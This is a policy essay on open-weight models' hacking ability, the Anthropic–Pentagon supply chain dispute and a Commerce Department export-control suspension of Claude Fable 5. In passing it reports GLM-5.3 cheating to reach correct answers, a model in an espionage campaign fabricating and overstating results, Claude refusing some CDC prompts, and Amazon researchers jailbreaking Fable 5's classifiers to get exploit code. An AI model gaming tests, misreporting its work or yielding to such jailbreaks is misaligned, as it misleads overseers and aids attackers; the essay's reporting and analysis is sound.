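*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial reason to portray a free competitor as dangerous, but these figures also make its own model's lead look small. They don't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models of August. Both success rates are below 14 per cent, whereas the best closed models reached 49 per cent in the July assessment, so either newer closed models were much better than Mythos Preview or the two teams ran the test differently. GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the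 testing company Irregular found the model could carry out multi-stage attacks but had cheated to get some correct answers.

Moonshot tried to limit the danger of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking material from its training. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without that removal. It still outperformed its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The small effect is unsurprising, since hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming and Moonshot kept the programming material. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That would still allow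 it to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one.

### How long the lag is

In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model released in February. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an Epoch AI index.

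The lag looks shorter for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months as of May 2026. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, found that most leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

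Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. About six months is therefore a reasonable estimate for hacking. It isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking, since the October estimate is no lower than AISI's earlier one.

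Publishing a model also does not mean that everyone who downloads it can run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A foreign intelligence agency could buy that equipment and a criminal gang could rent it, but few people have it at home. Smaller models need less equipment. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

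### Misuse of closed models

Attackers can use closed models without waiting for open weights. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent to spy on roughly 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. It was the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack on this scale outside a laboratory.

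Few of the intrusions succeeded. The tools were unsophisticated and mostly available to anyone, so the campaign was new mainly in its volume and how little human labour it needed. The model's output also overstated its findings and included some fabricated results, so the operators had to check it.

The campaign shows that a state can benefit from a rival country's frontier company without building or stealing a model. But the group depended on a service that Anthropic could monitor, and the company detected the campaign in September. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have watched its activity or banned it. AISI points out that people who have a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Closed models can spread hacking ability too, but their developers and host state keep some chance to interrupt its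 use.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The spread of these models would do less harm if they helped defenders at least as much as attackers. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the scholar Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that the balance between the two depends on what it costs each side to build and manage a capable organisation, and that those costs differ from one attacker or defender to another. She considered it too simple to assume, as many people do, that attackers have the advantage in computer networks because they need only one way in while defenders must guard everything.

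By this reasoning, a new model favours whichever side saves more by using it. Attackers and defenders both have to find flaws, and AI makes that easier for both. An attacker then needs an exploit for one flaw, whereas a defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every affected computer. Installation depends heavily on staff and scheduled downtime. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

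Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, within eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and the models' activity was fairly easy to detect, though this helps only organisations that monitor their networks. In April, the agency's head warned that AI would at first expose organisations that had neglected basic security. The agency also thinks AI can benefit security overall if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do.

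Some defenders already benefit from AI. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. IBM's 2024 study of data breaches found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. But these organisations probably also have larger security teams and newer equipment, so AI may not explain all of the savings.

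Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that organisations with old systems and little money gain least. These organisations face better-equipped attackers but lack the staff and money to use AI defences. The research concerns organisations in general, but a small water utility with ageing control equipment fits the description. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, says in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

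Familiar precautions still work, though. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted campaigns so far have exploited weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), several security experts argue that companies can control much of the danger from AI agents by restricting their permissions and monitoring what they do. A government might therefore protect a poor utility better by paying for a technician and replacement equipment than by giving it a frontier model that nobody there has time to use.

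### What a lead of several months is worth

A lead of about six months gives a host state's defenders time to prepare, as Anthropic intended when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. How much this helps depends on how fast they work:

*time to spare = lag − time to find and fix a flaw − time to install the fix*

Suppose a comparable open model appears six months after the original, and finding and fixing a flaw takes three months. A bank that installs updates within a month has two months to spare. A water utility that can stop its control system only once a year may take twelve months to install the fix, which would leave it exposed for nine months after the open model appears. Adding a second maintenance stop each year or doubling the lag between models would each cut those nine months to three. If attackers can work backwards from the published fix, as in the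 Firefox test, the utility's exposure begins earlier.

The lag also limits what a government gains by taking a closed model offline. If it acts three months after the model's release, it can keep that level of ability from others for only about three more months. Only a fast policy tool, such as export controls, can make use of that time.

For tasks that require a lead over an opponent, such as breaking into a well-defended network, the advantage lasts as long as the host state's companies stay ahead. A lead of the same number of months can also matter more when progress is faster. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3*, where he calls the months "denser now".

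Estimates by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, allow a rough calculation of this effect. Mozilla, which advocates open models, puts the general lag at about 4.4 months, and estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models could then handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could:

*2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.7*

If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3. But Mozilla estimates that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The value of the lead therefore depends on two growth rates that nobody can predict with much confidence.

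Using an AI lead to put pressure on other countries may shorten it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that American chip controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper, self-sufficient systems and give their models away. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of use in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. That shows strong demand, but it doesn't show that the controls caused it, since low prices would attract developers anyway. It is also impossible to observe how close Chinese companies would be to American ones if they had been free to buy more chips.

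China's government may have the most direct power to slow the spread of open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading ones. In October 2026, it proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. The Next Web reports that the American government's voluntary review of new models covers only closed ones so far. A Chinese ban could affect only future releases, because others have already downloaded the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

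## Whether a company can set limits on military use

Whoever downloads an open-weight model decides what to use it for, but the developer of a closed model can attach conditions to its use. In 2026, Anthropic insisted on two such conditions in its dealings with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The resulting dispute tested whether a company can hold its own government's armed forces to such terms.

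### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, under looser terms than those for the commercial version. These terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's decision.

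Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It handed over a finished model that ran on systems outside its control, so it could not read officials' requests, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, the company would have had to train a replacement, which the department would test before using. SpaceX can disable a Starlink terminal remotely, whereas Anthropic could do little more than sue for breach of contract or decline to supply the next version.

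Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some requests, a restriction that works without anyone at the company monitoring use. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The difference between contract terms and trained refusals mattered in court.

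In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

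Two episodes made the department more suspicious. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, and Lin noted that Michael had not identified anything the company did to stop the operation.

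### The ultimatum and the ban

On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI. He met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it, if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 pm on 27 February. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

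The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon, to stop selling computing power to Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave Hegseth the authority to impose this wider boycott.

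OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and accepted the "lawful purpose" wording that Anthropic had refused. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his employees as "safety theater".

Hegseth's announcement came before the supporting paperwork. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael still emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

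### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results, partly because Congress worded the laws differently.

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
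| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the law covers | To sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | To sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Reason the court found for the ban | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Set aside | Upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them over months of polite negotiation. Michael's assessment had warned that the company might disable Claude through back doors during a battle, but the government dropped that argument during the case. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining claim was that officials could not trust Anthropic,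 and Lin traced that distrust mainly to the company's criticism of the government.

To decide whether the ban was unlawful retaliation, Lin asked whether the government would have imposed it if Anthropic had kept quiet, and she thought it would not have. The limits had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and gave the company security clearances. No one in the department had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement. The department had also skipped steps that protect suppliers. For example, its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and wrote that the department was free to choose another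 supplier.

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product even with good intentions. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes how the product works. RedState quotes him as calling such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, while saying the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". According to National Law Review, the majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each military system that used Claude.

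The majority found no retaliation, reasoning that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same negotiations, which suggested to her that officials wanted to punish Anthropic in public and then quietly make a deal. Michael's email of 4 March fits her account better, because it is hard to see why an official would be close to signing a contract with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat to national security.

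The majority's argument about manipulation also fits the dispute only loosely. The Pentagon objected to two contract terms, but the court relied on refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model. Neither deleting those terms nor signing an "all lawful uses" clause would have changed Claude's training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

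Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so the law covers only subversive or deceptive interference. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of an online software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. On the majority's reading, almost every cloud company that serves the Pentagon could be a supply chain risk, and only the defence secretary's judgement would protect it.

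Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant this one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, though the dissent and the conflicting decision in California probably help Anthropic. The Pentagon's ban remains in force until the court acts.

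### How much each side needed the other

In Emerson's terms, the outcome depended on how badly each side needed the other and how easily each could find a substitute. Some civilian agencies replaced Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to do the same. It could sign with OpenAI within hours, but then had to test the new model, connect it to classified systems and retrain staff.

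The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The war also helped the Pentagon in court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the ban, partly because of an "active military conflict", and later cited the war to explain why Hegseth could act before hearing from Anthropic. The department was arguing that Claude was too dangerous to keep while relying on it in combat operations. An army may have to keep using equipment it distrusts until a replacement arrives, so the two positions are not quite contradictory.

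The 180 days ran out at the start of September, but it isn't clear that the department had finished. The Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but in the California case the government argued that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude "for sort of war activities", which doesn't rule out other uses. He also said Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, but RedState's account of the appeals court's opinion lists it among the uses that Anthropic permits.

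Officials were even less willing to give up Anthropic's hacking models. In April, White House staff talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began using it. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June because of the administration's own restrictions, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic had not refused the agency anything. When a state coerces a supplier it also relies on, it can lose access to that supplier's products.

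Anthropic depended much less on the Pentagon. Its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 per cent of the $67 billion in annualised revenue it reached in the third quarter of 2026. It stood to lose more business from other companies that work for the government. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

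Even so, Anthropic kept growing. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Government lawyers had already cited Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that the ban did little harm. Lin answered that the company had been operating under her injunction, which had suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott since 26 March. Anthropic's growth therefore shows only that it could survive losing the Pentagon's own business and its contractors' Pentagon work. Losing Amazon and Google as suppliers, which a court prevented, would have been far more serious.

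Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because most of its customers were civilians, as Kris would predict. A start-up that sold mainly to the military would probably have had to accept them or close.

### Whether the state compelled Anthropic

Hegseth wanted Claude without the two limits, but the Pentagon never forced Anthropic to provide it and replaced the company instead. The administration dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, and almost nine months after announcing the ban, it was still objecting to the company's terms. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition, but Amodei had repeatedly offered that help, so the threat went untested.

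Anthropic did not stop the military from doing anything, as far as the public record shows. Its refusal applied only to Claude, and the department could turn to other suppliers. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but he had said at their meeting that other suppliers would never hold such a veto. If he was right, a limit set by Anthropic alone could delay the department but not block it.

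The ban may have affected other companies more. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties asked the appeals court to reconsider. They argued that no AI company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. OpenAI and others may have asked for less because they had seen what happened to Anthropic, or OpenAI may just have wanted the contract. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what terms they would have sought otherwise.

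A ban can also lead contractors to stop using a product where the law still allows it. Contractors are barred from using Claude in work for the Pentagon, but National Law Review says it is unclear whether this covers tools that only indirectly support a contract, such as accounting software. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. The Pentagon would then get part of the boycott it had admitted it could not legally order.

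### Who should decide

The case against Anthropic is that voters did not choose its executives. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Those risks were that a constrained model might fail during an operation and that an unconstrained one might invent targets.

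This is a good argument against letting a company command soldiers, which Anthropic did not ask to do. In Feldman's terms, Anthropic claimed a right to decide what it would supply and left it to the government to authorise force. A democracy can give its generals full authority over how they fight without requiring every business to sell them whatever they want.

Another problem with the argument is that the executive branch is only one part of democratic government. Congress wrote the procurement laws, and under section 3252 it required the defence secretary to explain in writing, before excluding a supplier, why milder measures would not work. Lin found that Hegseth had asserted this without considering any such measures. Hegseth was appointed by an elected president, but ignoring conditions set by an elected legislature gives him a weaker democratic claim than his statement implies.

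Accountability becomes a stronger objection when a company decides case by case. If the two limits are in a contract, officials know about them before they sign and can buy something else for the forbidden work. If commanders have to phone the company for an exception during an operation, an unelected executive decides whether they can use the tool they need. Michael was right to object to that arrangement, but he presented it as evidence that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations, although by his own account the company was offering a way to relax its limits. Hegseth could have rejected the offer and still known exactly what the contract allowed.

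The case for Anthropic starts from a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse terms. A company has a particularly good reason to refuse when it believes its product will fail at a task, because it knows the product better than the buyer does. Amodei made this kind of argument about autonomous weapons. The limit he defended is like a crane maker's limit on the weight its crane may lift. Such a limit should change as the technology improves, and the buyer can check it. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before use, so it did not have to take Anthropic's word for what the model could do.

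His argument about surveillance was political. An American agency can lawfully buy location records, shopping histories and other personal data from brokers. Linking such records for every American used to take more analysts than any agency had, which protected people's privacy where the law did not. An AI model that can read and connect the records does most of that work, and each step is still legal. A promise to do only what is lawful therefore gives people little protection. The executive branch also usually makes the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret.

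Anthropic's argument about the law therefore had merit, but a company's contract is a poor substitute for legislation. Anthropic's limit covered only its own product, so any agency that wanted to carry out such surveillance could use a rival's model. The company also could not see whether officials obeyed the limit. A law would bind the agency whichever model it used, and courts and legislators could investigate violations.

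The freedom to refuse would also protect companies whose values the public liked less. A future supplier could forbid the government to use its model to collect taxes or to investigate the supplier itself. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to set limits has to either accept the same right for that supplier or explain which limits are legitimate and who decides.

On balance, a company should be free to set limits on military use if it states them before the sale and does not change them during an operation, and if the government can use another supplier. Anthropic's two limits met those conditions. The reported shutoff of Starlink at Kherson did not, because Ukraine's commanders had no warning and no equivalent service. If every frontier company refused the same lawful task, the government would have no other supplier, and the companies' executives would together be setting defence policy.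 The government would then have a good argument for compelling at least one of them, although Congress should first decide whether the task ought to be lawful.

### Kris's reforms in both directions

Kris proposes restricting the conditions that suppliers may attach to government purchases and protecting companies against state retaliation. He reserves utility-style regulation for extreme cases.

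Rules restricting the conditions that suppliers place on military use could be mild or severe. A mild rule might require suppliers to disclose every limit before signing, forbid them to demand approval of particular operations, and oblige them to keep serving the government while it changes supplier. Anthropic could have kept both its limits under such a rule. A severe rule might forbid all limits on lawful use, which would turn Hegseth's January order into law for every supplier. It would also make the gaps in surveillance law more dangerous, because no company could refuse to take part in the surveillance those gaps allow.

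Utility regulation goes further. A utility must serve everyone at approved prices, and in return the state usually protects it from competition. This arrangement makes sense when customers have no other supplier, as with AT&T's telephone monopoly. The Pentagon had several AI suppliers in 2026, so the case for treating any of them as a utility was weak. It would become stronger if one company gained a long lead over its rivals. If the government then regulated that company as a utility, it would also be one of the company's most demanding customers, and could use its regulatory powers to win contract disputes.

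This makes protection against retaliation more important as regulation grows. American law already offers some protection by requiring certain procedures, but the two rulings show how uncertain that protection is. Lin set the designation aside partly because the department had not followed the procedures. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit's majority treated similar failings as harmless because Hegseth would have made the same decision anyway. If that is the test, the procedures protect a company only when following them could have changed the official's decision.

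Congress could give companies stronger protection by adopting Henderson's reading of the law and requiring evidence of hostile or deceptive conduct before a designation. It could also limit a ban to the systems where the product creates a risk. The Pentagon could still refuse Claude because it disliked Anthropic's terms, but it would have to do so as an ordinary customer, without telling its contractors that the company was a threat to national security.

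## Whether a government can stop or inspect a frontier model

The Pentagon's ban left Anthropic free to sell Claude to everyone else. In June 2026, the Commerce Department caused the company to withdraw its two newest models from every customer.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 was for general use. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them cautiously, so that they would also block many requests that were probably harmless.

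Researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The restriction applied worldwide, including inside the United States and to Anthropic's own staff. Export law defines a foreign national as someone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The restrictions were to last until the department changed them in another letter.

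Lutnick's order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American address or credit card does not prove citizenship. Even the Mythos 5 partners, whom Anthropic knew by name, had foreign employees. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully violates an export control can go to prison for up to 20 years. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, though older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

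The two sides disagree about how much warning the company had. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Politico found Amodei had resisted calls to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which supports Sacks's account of the request.

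### What Anthropic agreed to

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Anthropic could again offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

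By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The settlement also affected ordinary customers, because the classifier interrupts more harmless programming work than before.

The company made four broader commitments to the government:

- to give designated agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them;
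- to report serious jailbreaks quickly and share the safeguards it builds in response;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

These concessions are smaller than they look. Anthropic had already been working with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it mentioned no penalty for breaking the new promises. But Lutnick could still reimpose the controls with a letter, which gives the company a strong reason to keep its promises.

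Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. But the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which sounds easy to find and use. Its overall rating would depend on how the scale weighs the four scores, and the companies writing the scale would also have to follow it.

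### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually applies it by publishing a rule that lists a product, after which exporters must apply for licences. The bureau can also send a single company a confidential "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without a public rule. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the Anthropic letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

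Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which fit this purpose awkwardly. The first was a regulation on military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military intelligence use the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The second was a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

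A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. If an engineer in Paris asks Fable 5 to check some code, the model runs in a data centre in the United States and only text is sent back to her. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether the export might be the model's weights, its answers, or the use of the running model.

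The weights are the easiest case because they are clearly a technology, but the engineer in Paris never receives them. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might need to repair the safeguards.

Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include certain hacking software. A working exploit could therefore qualify, but a recipe or a meeting summary would not. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, not any particular kind of answer.

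That leaves use of the running model, which is what the government restricted. The rule on foreigners inside the United States covers only the release of technology to them. In 2016, the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. This suggests many members doubted that existing law covered such use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle a question.

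The government's best reply is probably that access to a model can reveal some of its technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of copying Claude's abilities this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code counts as an export, but giving them the version that a computer runs does not, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, figure out much of the source code from it.

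On this evidence, Commerce's authority looks fairly secure over model weights but weak over ordinary use. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The Act also exempts most export decisions from the law that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so nobody found out whether the government would have won in court.

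### Great power without rules

Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, unlike that of the Pentagon's supply chain designation. He objected that the government had used a "kill switch" on disputed facts and without any standard for when a model is dangerous enough to justify it. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth treated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, which made it easier to suspect a grudge. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a process.

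On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised many of the same concerns with Lutnick in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restrictions. They also asked whether the department had followed the Act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public before controlling an emerging technology.

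At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said there was no interagency review because an is-informed letter does not require one. When a member asked about a proposal for more rulemaking, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global (2026).

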